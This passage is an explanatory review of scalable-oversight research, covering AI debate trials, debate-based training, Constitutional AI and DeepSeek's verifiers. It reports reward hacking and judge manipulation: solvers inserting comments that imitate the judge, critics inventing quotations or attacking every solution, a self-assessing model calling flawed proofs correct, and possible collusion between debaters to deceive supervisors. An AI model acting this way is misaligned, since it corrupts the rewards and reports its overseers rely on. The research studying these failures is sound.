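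Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

Unlike the other pairs, those that gained had a critic that was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% once a critic was present. With only five pairs, other differences between the models might explain the pattern just as well.

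Models in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, consistent with the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation, but debate helped in only three pairs. The judge benefits only if the critic is better at checking than the judge is.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, which were supposed to narrow the dispute to one checkable claim, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time in the pairs that had shown a gain. Debate therefore worked here mainly as a single independent critique, much like CriticGPT. The later exchanges might still matter in training, where the prospect of a reply gives a debater an incentive to avoid claims it can't defend.

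### Judges who already have an opinion

On many real questions, unlike questions about an unfamiliar story, people have made up their minds before the debate begins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, tested debate with such judges, using claims about COVID-19. The team recruited judges who accepted the scientific consensus and judges who were skeptical of it, and analyzed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the benefit was greater for those who held mainstream views. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

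In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten topics most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person saw only one session and stated a view before and after it.

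Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who saw a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who saw a consultancy. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, so each comparison rests on roughly a hundred people. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. After the sessions, it was about nine points ahead, which is less than the two changes suggest, and its 57.6% is not far above guessing.

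The researchers asked AI judges about the same statements:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

They also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if its assigned belief was true (from 91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate if it was false (from 13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, improving from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.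 A judge that kept its false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

Groups of judges did better than individuals, as long as they didn't have to agree. When the researchers weighted several people's votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Letting people talk it over after the debate added nothing. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus made them less accurate, largely because judges in the minority gave in whether or not they were right.

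### How much of the gain comes from hidden text

The largest gains in these trials came when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and much of that gain came from quotes. Khan and colleagues tested quotes and arguments separately. AI judges did worst with arguments alone, better with both, and best with quotes alone, because any free-form argument gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. In a survey, 81% of the human judges reported relying mostly on quotes. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that longer debates hadn't helped on QuALITY, which suggests the judge gained little from hearing the two sides answer each other.

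Having an opponent helped judges, mainly because the two sides competed over which evidence the judge saw. Their arguments about that evidence mattered much less. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, but judges did worse with consultants. A consultant has no opponent and chooses all the quotes the judge sees. In a debate, each side can quote what the other leaves out, so the judge gets a fairer selection.

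The programming trials fit the same description. The judge could see the whole problem, but a good critic could supply something the judge hadn't thought of, such as an input that made the program fail. Like a quote, such an input was easy to check once found. In the logic puzzles, by contrast, the honest debater could offer only a correct explanation, and the judge had to be good enough at logic to recognize that it was correct.

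These experiments support debate mainly for supervisors who lack time, like the reader of the water-mains report. They offer much less support for questions like the tax forecast, where no decisive passage exists to quote. The trials also relied on judges being able to trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues warned that without a way to verify quotes, the dishonest side could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

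### A consultant who has to lie

Consultancy is an easy opponent for debate to beat. Take a judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time, whatever the consultant argues. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer in half of the cases, the judge will be right 90% of the time in one half and 10% in the other, or 50% overall. Now let the consultant defend the answer it thinks is correct, and suppose it is right 84% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the questions without a hidden text. The judge's accuracy becomes

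0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.77.

The same gullible judge now scores 77% instead of 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's 54% after consultancy in the trial by Khan and colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do with an adviser that was usually right.

When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself, debate's advantage in overall accuracy disappeared. Consultancy gave higher accuracy on the questions with a hidden text, and debate at best matched it on the rest.

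But overall accuracy is the wrong measure for training. The judge in the example still accepts 90% of the consultant's wrong answers, so a model trained on those verdicts would learn to repeat its own mistakes. When the stronger model had chosen wrongly, judges in the DeepMind trials noticed far more often after a debate than after a consultancy, though they also rejected a few more right answers. Elasky and colleagues found a similar result with a consultant that always argued for its own solution. Debate still has an advantage in a fairer comparison, but the advantage is in catching errors, and it depends on which models take part.

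### Why people and AI judges got different results

The earlier results don't support the basic difference between human and AI judges that the title of Carro and colleagues' paper suggests. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both people and GPT-4 Turbo. Neither had seen the story, so both had a lot to learn from a debate.

In the later trial, five of the six AI judges in the table scored at least 84.9% before the debates, probably because the facts had appeared in their training data. Debates could therefore give them little new information, but a skilled defense of the false statement could still persuade them to abandon a correct answer. The human judges started below 50%, so they had more room to improve and fewer correct answers to abandon. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation.

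The judge's skill also matters. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell almost to chance after the debates, and the weakest judge in the DeepMind trials also did better without a debate. Such models may be too weak to tell a good argument from a bad one. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat stronger than the judge, but not too much stronger. The human judges don't quite fit this pattern, because they improved even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 on these topics was presumably the largest.

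AI judges also have weaknesses that debaters can benefit from without trying to. Khan and colleagues found that these judges favored longer arguments, changed their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, and sometimes believed quotes marked as unverified. The researchers had to limit the length of arguments and judge every debate twice, once in each order. The order of the answers affected their human judges much less than it affected GPT-3.5, but no less than it affected GPT-4 Turbo.

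The human results vary just as widely, from no gain in 2022 to 88% accuracy in 2024 and 57.6% in 2026, probably in large part because the setups differed. The judges in 2022 could look at the story, so they needed less help. Those who reached 88% had passed a selection test, judged many debates and could rely on verified quotes. The people recruited by Carro and colleagues judged a single debate on an unfamiliar subject, between two advisers with no shared text to quote from. This setup is a harder test of debate and is closer to supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor.

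## What happened when models were trained by debate?

The debaters in those trials did not learn from the judge's verdicts. In training, every verdict becomes a reward, so the debaters gradually adapt to the judge. Suppose the reader of the water-mains report tends to reject any draft that a critic calls "dangerously misleading". In a trial this hardly matters, because few critics use the phrase. A critic in training will eventually try it, win, and use it more often, until it appears in critiques of both good and bad drafts. The verdicts then depend on the phrase instead of the drafts, and the model that writes the drafts can no longer learn from them.

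Training also changes what researchers need to measure. In a trial, they measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but training is meant to produce a model that gives good answers without a debate. In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they would deploy only the model's first answer and discard the critiques and replies. They would even accept a critic that lies, as long as the first answers improve.

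### Training debaters on hidden stories

In Anthropic's fall 2023 debate update, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported the earliest of these training experiments. Versions of Claude 2 filled every role, and the debates were about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. The winning statement received a reward that grew with the judge's preference for it, and the losing statement received an equal penalty. Meanwhile, the judge trained on the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

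On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from making better use of the arguments. Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from training the judge. That training required correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model's work.

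NYU's Alignment Research Group then kept the judge fixed and varied only the debaters. In its preliminary results, more skilled debaters made the judge more accurate, but so did more skilled models trained without an opponent.

The group's later experiment was more favorable to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate. Their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they first tuned on human verdicts from earlier trials because the ordinary version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time. The debater's training had four steps:

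1. The model imitates transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It debates a copy of itself. At each of its turns it writes two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continues from both.
3. Each speech gets a score, which is the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it.
4. The model trains to make the higher-scoring speech more likely.

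After two rounds of this, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than it had been with debaters that only imitated transcripts. The debaters had received no correct answers, only the judge's opinion. To find out where debate's advantage came from, the researchers compared it with three forms of consultancy:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who defends the right answer half the time | 68% |
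| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Most of the difference came from the judge seeing both sides. Replies added little, since the judge did just as well when each debater gave only one speech. This matches the trials without training, in which judges relied mainly on quotes.

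However, training did change debaters and consultants in different ways. The debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants grew repetitive and made the judge no more accurate. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they hadn't trained with, GPT-4o. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned what persuaded the judge they trained with.

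Radhakrishnan and Arnesen's team both assigned each debater an answer to defend, so their experiments could test whether a judge improved, but not whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers itself.

### Debate as a reward for solving problems

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested exactly that in "Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF", published in August 2026. Their game works like this:

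1. Alice thinks about a mathematics problem in private, then writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. In some runs, Alice writes a reply.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

The judge repeats the last step eight times because its verdicts vary. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's is one minus that share. If six verdicts favor Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

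Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and each role is trained on about half of each batch of examples. To train a particular turn, the system runs the debate once up to that point, generates several versions of the turn, and continues the debate from each version to the end. It can then compare, for example, the rewards of different critiques of the same solution.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that they never updated. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

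For comparison, they trained the model in two other ways. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw Alice's solution but no critique. The other method used a verifiable reward, where a program compared her final answer with the correct one. This provided an approximate ceiling on performance.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
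| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45.

Debate's two-point advantage is probably real but hard to measure precisely. The team combined three baseline runs and four debate runs, and calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure also depends on a ceiling from a single run.

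#### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

The table compares each method at its peak, which a developer without the correct answers couldn't identify. The baseline got worse after its peak, while debate stayed close to its best, so debate's practical advantage could be much larger than two points.

The baseline declined because the judge stopped telling right answers from wrong ones. The team measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

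MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones.

Suppose a model gives 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones to a set of math problems. The judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so training strongly favors correct answers. Later the model has learned to sound convincing, and the judge accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The model's average reward has risen from 0.72 to 0.96, but the MCC has fallen to 0.20. A correct answer now earns 0.99 on average and a wrong one 0.9, so training favors correct answers only slightly.

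Something like this happened in the baseline, where Alice learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an imaginary Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also used an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice mostly didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed the problem was flawed.

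Tricks like these easily carry over to new problems. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems, but the model rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward there. A likely reason is that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Training on even a few problems where cheating is rewarded might therefore teach a model to cheat on many others.

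The researchers also checked for the cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018, in which debaters forget how to expose lies once everyone is honest. They matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%. The researchers found no clear cycles.

### Keeping the critic under control

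Debate stopped Alice from hacking the judge but let Bob hack it instead. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased toward long arguments. Bob also had an advantage because he saw Alice's solution before writing his critique, while she had to prepare for any objection he might raise.

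The team solved this by penalizing critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked about equally well. Bob's private reasoning had no length limit. But a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, so the judge could miss some of the flaws Bob finds. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

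Even with the limits, the critiques were not what the researchers had hoped for. Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that her solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In some runs, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often did so at first, but he earned nothing if the judge then accepted the solution, and by late in training he rarely did so.

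Further runs suggest that the judge was part of the problem. The researchers trained Bob alone, this time using the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. So Bob could learn which solutions were wrong, but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

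Simpler remedies did worse than training Alice without Bob. Asking the judge to choose between two of Alice's solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her performance then fell sharply.

#### A weaker judge

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debate. It stayed reliable longest when it saw a critique and a reply with each solution, less long with a critique alone, and least long with neither. With a reply from Alice, training with the weakened judge almost matched the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. Adding a reply made no difference for the ordinary judge.

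This is the best evidence so far that a longer debate can make up for a weaker judge. However, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading problems, and the judge was easily swayed. Alice replied with capital letters and accusations of her own. Her solutions still improved, and the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides.

### A critic that misled the judge

Earlier in 2026, Wells and colleagues had run a similar experiment with a different outcome. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on problems from MATH, an older and easier collection. Their main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The share of correct solutions rose during debate training and ended between the shares reached by training with the judge alone and by training on correct answers. But the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

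The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotional language. In the version where it spoke twice, it would first agree that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in its final statement, when the other side could no longer reply. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the same trend was slower and milder, but debate had no visible advantage over the other kinds of training. The published comparison covers one run of each kind, so small differences mean little.

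A model can learn from a judge that is getting worse, as the example with 70 correct and 30 wrong answers shows. Suppose harsh critiques lead the judge to accept only 14 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. More than half of its verdicts are mistaken, but a correct answer still earns 0.2 on average and a wrong one earns nothing. Since training compares several attempts at the same problem, this difference is enough to favor correct answers. If the critic wins every debate, the difference disappears, which is presumably why accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit. The runs by Wells and colleagues may have ended before that point.

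### A cheap substitute for training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested debate rules. To avoid the expense of full training runs, they imitated training by selecting from many attempts. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored every exchange. The team then calculated what would happen if each side picked the best of several attempts.

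Selecting the best of ten random draws from 50 solutions raises the top-scoring solution's chance of being chosen from 2% to about 18%:

1 − (49/50)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions that pleased the judge raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy, a small-scale example of reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Adding a reply helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. The gains on programming and puzzles were larger than those from letting the solver think longer.

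Selecting the strongest critiques as well made almost no difference, so a critic that had not been adapted to the solver or the judge was about as effective as one chosen to win. If that held in training, developers could skip the adversarial part of debate, which encourages judge hacking.

The results on the ten programming problems suggest that a better critic would help when it can correctly work out an input on which the program fails, since the most convincing critique contains one. On five of the problems, selecting the most persuasive critiques picked out ones with a correct failing input, and accuracy rose. On another, none of the critiques had one, and selection made the results worse. The main results also cover only 28 questions. The debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic would sometimes list and retract several supposed flaws before finding a real one, by which time the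 judge had reason to distrust it.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| How they adapted | Training | Training | Selection among samples |
| Length of critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
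| Result | Better solutions and a stable judge | Better solutions but a misled judge | A critic helped, but selecting critiques added little |

The word limits are the most obvious reason DeepMind's judge held up better than Wells and colleagues' judge, since DeepMind's runs failed without them. The strength of the judge probably mattered too. When DeepMind weakened its judge, Bob started bluffing, much like the critics that Llama judged. In trials by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped only if the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them, and a weak judge may be unable to check them.

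The problems also differed in difficulty. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its reasoning. Qwen3-30B therefore had less to gain from getting better at mathematics than DeepMind's solver and critic, which both had a lot left to learn.

The disagreement about whether the critic needs to adapt is harder to settle. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic. Selection may hide this problem because it only chooses among answers to one question, whereas in training a solver can learn a habit that gets past the same critic on every question.

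*RLAC* (2025), a related method that trains a program-writing model against a critic, shows how this happens. The critic proposes a test that it predicts the program will fail, and a separate check determines whether the program fails. With a fixed critic, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the model learned to get around the critic's usual tests. The share stayed above 39% when the critic was trained alongside the model. The final programs passed 93.3% of a standard set of tasks with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one.

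This suggests that adaptation matters in longer training, though the final gain was only about one point. *RLAC* also avoids the hardest part of debate, because the check exposes false accusations and the critic earns nothing for them. A judge of a report or a research plan usually has no such check.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the least success. Guan and Hou trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a more elaborate game, in which one model splits a claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The game is meant to stop a debater from hiding an error in a part that nobody can check. Neither model learned much. The first often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original, and the second usually guessed close to 50%. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. But such small models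 may not have been able to play the game at all, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

### What debate training costs

In DeepMind's experiment, debate took longer than the baseline to reach its peak. Each example required a critique as well as a solution, and only about half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems. The team also cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two players from destabilizing each other. Separate models for Alice and Bob would prevent them from interfering with each other's learning, but would double the memory needed.

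Small experiments are affordable. A run of 100 steps cost Wells and colleagues about $250, though comparing several setups with repeats could cost thousands. Arcadia's substitute for training cost around $500 per question, because every additional turn multiplies the number of exchanges. Guan and Hou's largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds. A developer would have to weigh the money and time against the baseline's tendency to get worse without warning.

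### Beyond mathematics problems

Nobody has yet shown that debate training works on tasks without an answer key, which are the most important ones for scalable oversight. The judge of a mathematics solution can redo the calculation, but the judge of a policy report may have to rely on which side sounds more reasonable, which could make a debater's bluffs harder to resist. Progress would also be harder to measure without correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using the verdicts of a much stronger AI judge, which plays no part in the training, in place of those answers. This would miss any errors that also fool the stronger judge.

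DeepMind's problems had short solutions and a single final answer, so they also left long tasks untested. An AI agent that spends hours on a piece of software may leave a record millions of tokens long. Its critic would have to find a hidden flaw in that record, then explain it to a judge within whatever word limit keeps the game stable. DeepMind also scored only Alice's final answer, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as a success.

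No person judged the debates in these training experiments. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, by tuning their judge on human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues expect that people will eventually design the rules and audit the results, while older AI models do the judging. Human judges have different weaknesses from AI judges, so word limits that suit Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may not suit people. Carro and colleagues mention juries of judges as a possible defense against judge hacking, but the case for them is still mostly theoretical.

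DeepMind's models were capable but were among Google's smaller, cheaper ones. A much stronger critic might find more real flaws or better ways to fool the judge. The experiments so far can't show which effect would be stronger in a leading developer's largest model.

They also provide little evidence about a model that already has aims of its own. The DeepMind team did instruct Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy was very low at first, but training soon taught her to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction is much easier to overcome than a goal the model has learned. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Two copies of a model that preferred to deceive their supervisor could agree not to challenge each other's false claims, so the method has to start with a model that isn't yet inclined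 to do so.

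## Which of these ideas had reached production training by 2026?

Researchers trained the debaters in those experiments to study them, not to release them. In published work, amplification and recursive reward modeling got no further in their original forms. Yet some released models did learn from the judgments of other AI models. The claim that scalable oversight saw little production use therefore seems true of the 2018 designs, as far as published accounts go, but false of several simpler methods that share their basic idea:

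- AI feedback on written principles, where a model compares two outputs and picks the one that better fits a principle
- rubric grading, where a model scores an output against a list of criteria
- self-critique, where a model judges its own output or that of a copy
- trained verifiers, which are models trained specifically to find errors in another model's work

None of these requires two competing models, a person who splits up questions, or a series of assistants that each help people judge the next.

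### Constitutional AI

The clearest case is *Constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic introduced in December 2022 and later used to train Claude, its commercial assistant. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. Their earlier assistant had learned to give evasive answers because the contractors who labeled them rewarded evasion. The new method replaced human labels for harmfulness with 16 short principles, one of which is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

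The team started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. The first stage improved its answers:

1. The model answers a request meant to provoke something harmful, such as how to get into a neighbor's wifi.
2. It receives a principle, drawn at random, and criticizes its own answer.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. It repeats the last two steps with other principles, for four revisions in all.
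5. A pretrained model trains to give the revised answers directly, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage was RLHF with an AI judge for harmfulness:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request.
2. A judge model reads both answers and one of the principles, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one.
3. A reward model learns from these estimates and from human comparisons of helpfulness.
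4. The assistant trains to maximize the reward model's score.

People supplied 135,296 of the comparisons, about 43%, and the AI judge supplied the other 182,831. In one version, the judge reasoned in writing before it chose. This made it nearly certain every time, and the assistant then learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the judge's stated confidence to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

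People who chatted with the finished assistants and compared their answers found the constitutional assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. It was also almost never evasive. But the team had told these testers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. The people who labeled data for the older assistant had no such instruction, so part of the advantage may come from clearer instructions and not from the AI judge.

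The method also led to mild reward hacking. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases assuring users that they were valued and cared for.

#### What it shares with the 2018 proposals

Bai and colleagues cite the amplification and debate papers as proposals for "scaling supervision", their term for using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently. Their first stage resembles one round of amplification because the model criticizes and rewrites an answer in several steps, then learns to produce the result in one. Unlike amplification, this stage doesn't split questions into smaller ones or use the improved model to help with harder questions.

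The second stage partly resembles recursive reward modeling, because a model that people have already trained helps to supervise another. In the 2018 proposal, though, the assistant helps a person reach a verdict, whereas in this stage the person writes the principles and the AI judge decides alone.

The criticism was the least necessary part. It was often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were usually less harmful anyway, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without it. Bai and colleagues kept it mainly because it made the model's reasoning easier to follow. A false criticism does more damage in debate or recursive reward modeling, because a judge may believe it.

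Constitutional AI also addressed an easier problem. People could recognize harmful answers without help, and the final test relied on their judgments. The method saved them a lot of labeling, which makes it scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, but it didn't show that AI can supervise work that people can't judge. Bai and colleagues wrote that this might be possible if the supervising AI keeps up with the abilities of the system it supervises and stays aligned with human intentions. The 2018 proposals were attempts to meet those conditions.

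### Rubrics and verifiers at DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published an unusually detailed account of the rewards used to train a released model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two main kinds. Fixed rules check the outcome of reasoning tasks and of tasks where the model acts as an agent. For general requests, an AI model grades each answer against a rubric specific to that request. DeepSeek (2025) made the model available in its app, on its website and to programmers in December 2025, so this counts as production use.

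For the water-mains report, a rubric might require a range of costs, a source for every figure and a discussion of the leakage records. A grader following it would mark down the draft with a single confident figure, but might accept the footnote to the survey that never took place, because a footnote looks like a source. The rubric lists what the judge should look for but adds no new information. A debater arguing against the draft would have reason to check whether the survey took place.

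#### A verifier with its own checker

DeepSeek went further with mathematical proofs. A proof may have no final answer that a program can compare with the correct one, and even where there is one, a model can reach it by faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, note that models rewarded only for final answers often accept proofs with obvious errors. They therefore trained a judge before they trained a model to write proofs:

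1. A model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503, most of them from competitions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. A verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. If the mathematician's score was s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.
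3. Mathematicians graded the verifier's lists of faults, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give similar grades.
4. The verifier trained again, with its reward now multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.
5. Another model learned to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the main part of its reward.

Without the meta-verifier, a verifier that correctly gave a flawed proof a score of 0 would earn the full reward even if it had made up the flaw. Adding the meta-verifier raised the average grade for the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned those grades, so the increase may partly reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, whether or not they are better.

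The researchers also found a problem with self-critique. When they asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. They responded by making honest self-assessment part of the reward. As long as the answer follows the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

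The quality of the self-assessment is the product of two numbers. One measures how close the model's own score is to the verifier's, and the other is the meta-verifier's grade for the model's analysis. If that grade is 1 whenever the two scores agree, the rewards work out as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
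| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a valid proof therefore does better to report the failure than to present a flawed proof as valid. It does better still to look for errors and fix them before it answers.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find and labeling took longer, so the team gradually automated it. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. The team sent the remaining proofs to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

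The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results required a lot of computing, with up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 checks of each candidate proof. But mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the scores are much better evidence than the meta-verifier's grades.

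This method is closer to recursive reward modeling than Constitutional AI is. Checking whether a reported fault exists is easier than finding one, so a model trained to check reported faults helps train the verifier that finds them, and the verifier then supervises the model that writes proofs. The verifier gains nothing by making up errors, which discourages the false accusations that critics made in DeepMind's debate experiment. But the proof-writing model can't answer the verifier's objections, and there is no third level of checking. The mathematicians could judge the proofs, the lists of faults and the final results themselves, so the method remains untested on work that no expert can check.

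DeepSeek used the same data and reward method to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version of its main model, and released the two models together.

| Proposal from 2018 | Closest relative in a released model | What the relative leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A model that grades answers against a rubric, in DeepSeek-V3.2 | An opponent with a reason to look for errors |
| Amplification | Training on answers that the model has criticized and rewritten, in Constitutional AI | Splitting questions up, and repeating the loop on harder ones |
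| Recursive reward modeling | A verifier with a meta-verifier, in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | People who judge with the models' help, and further levels |

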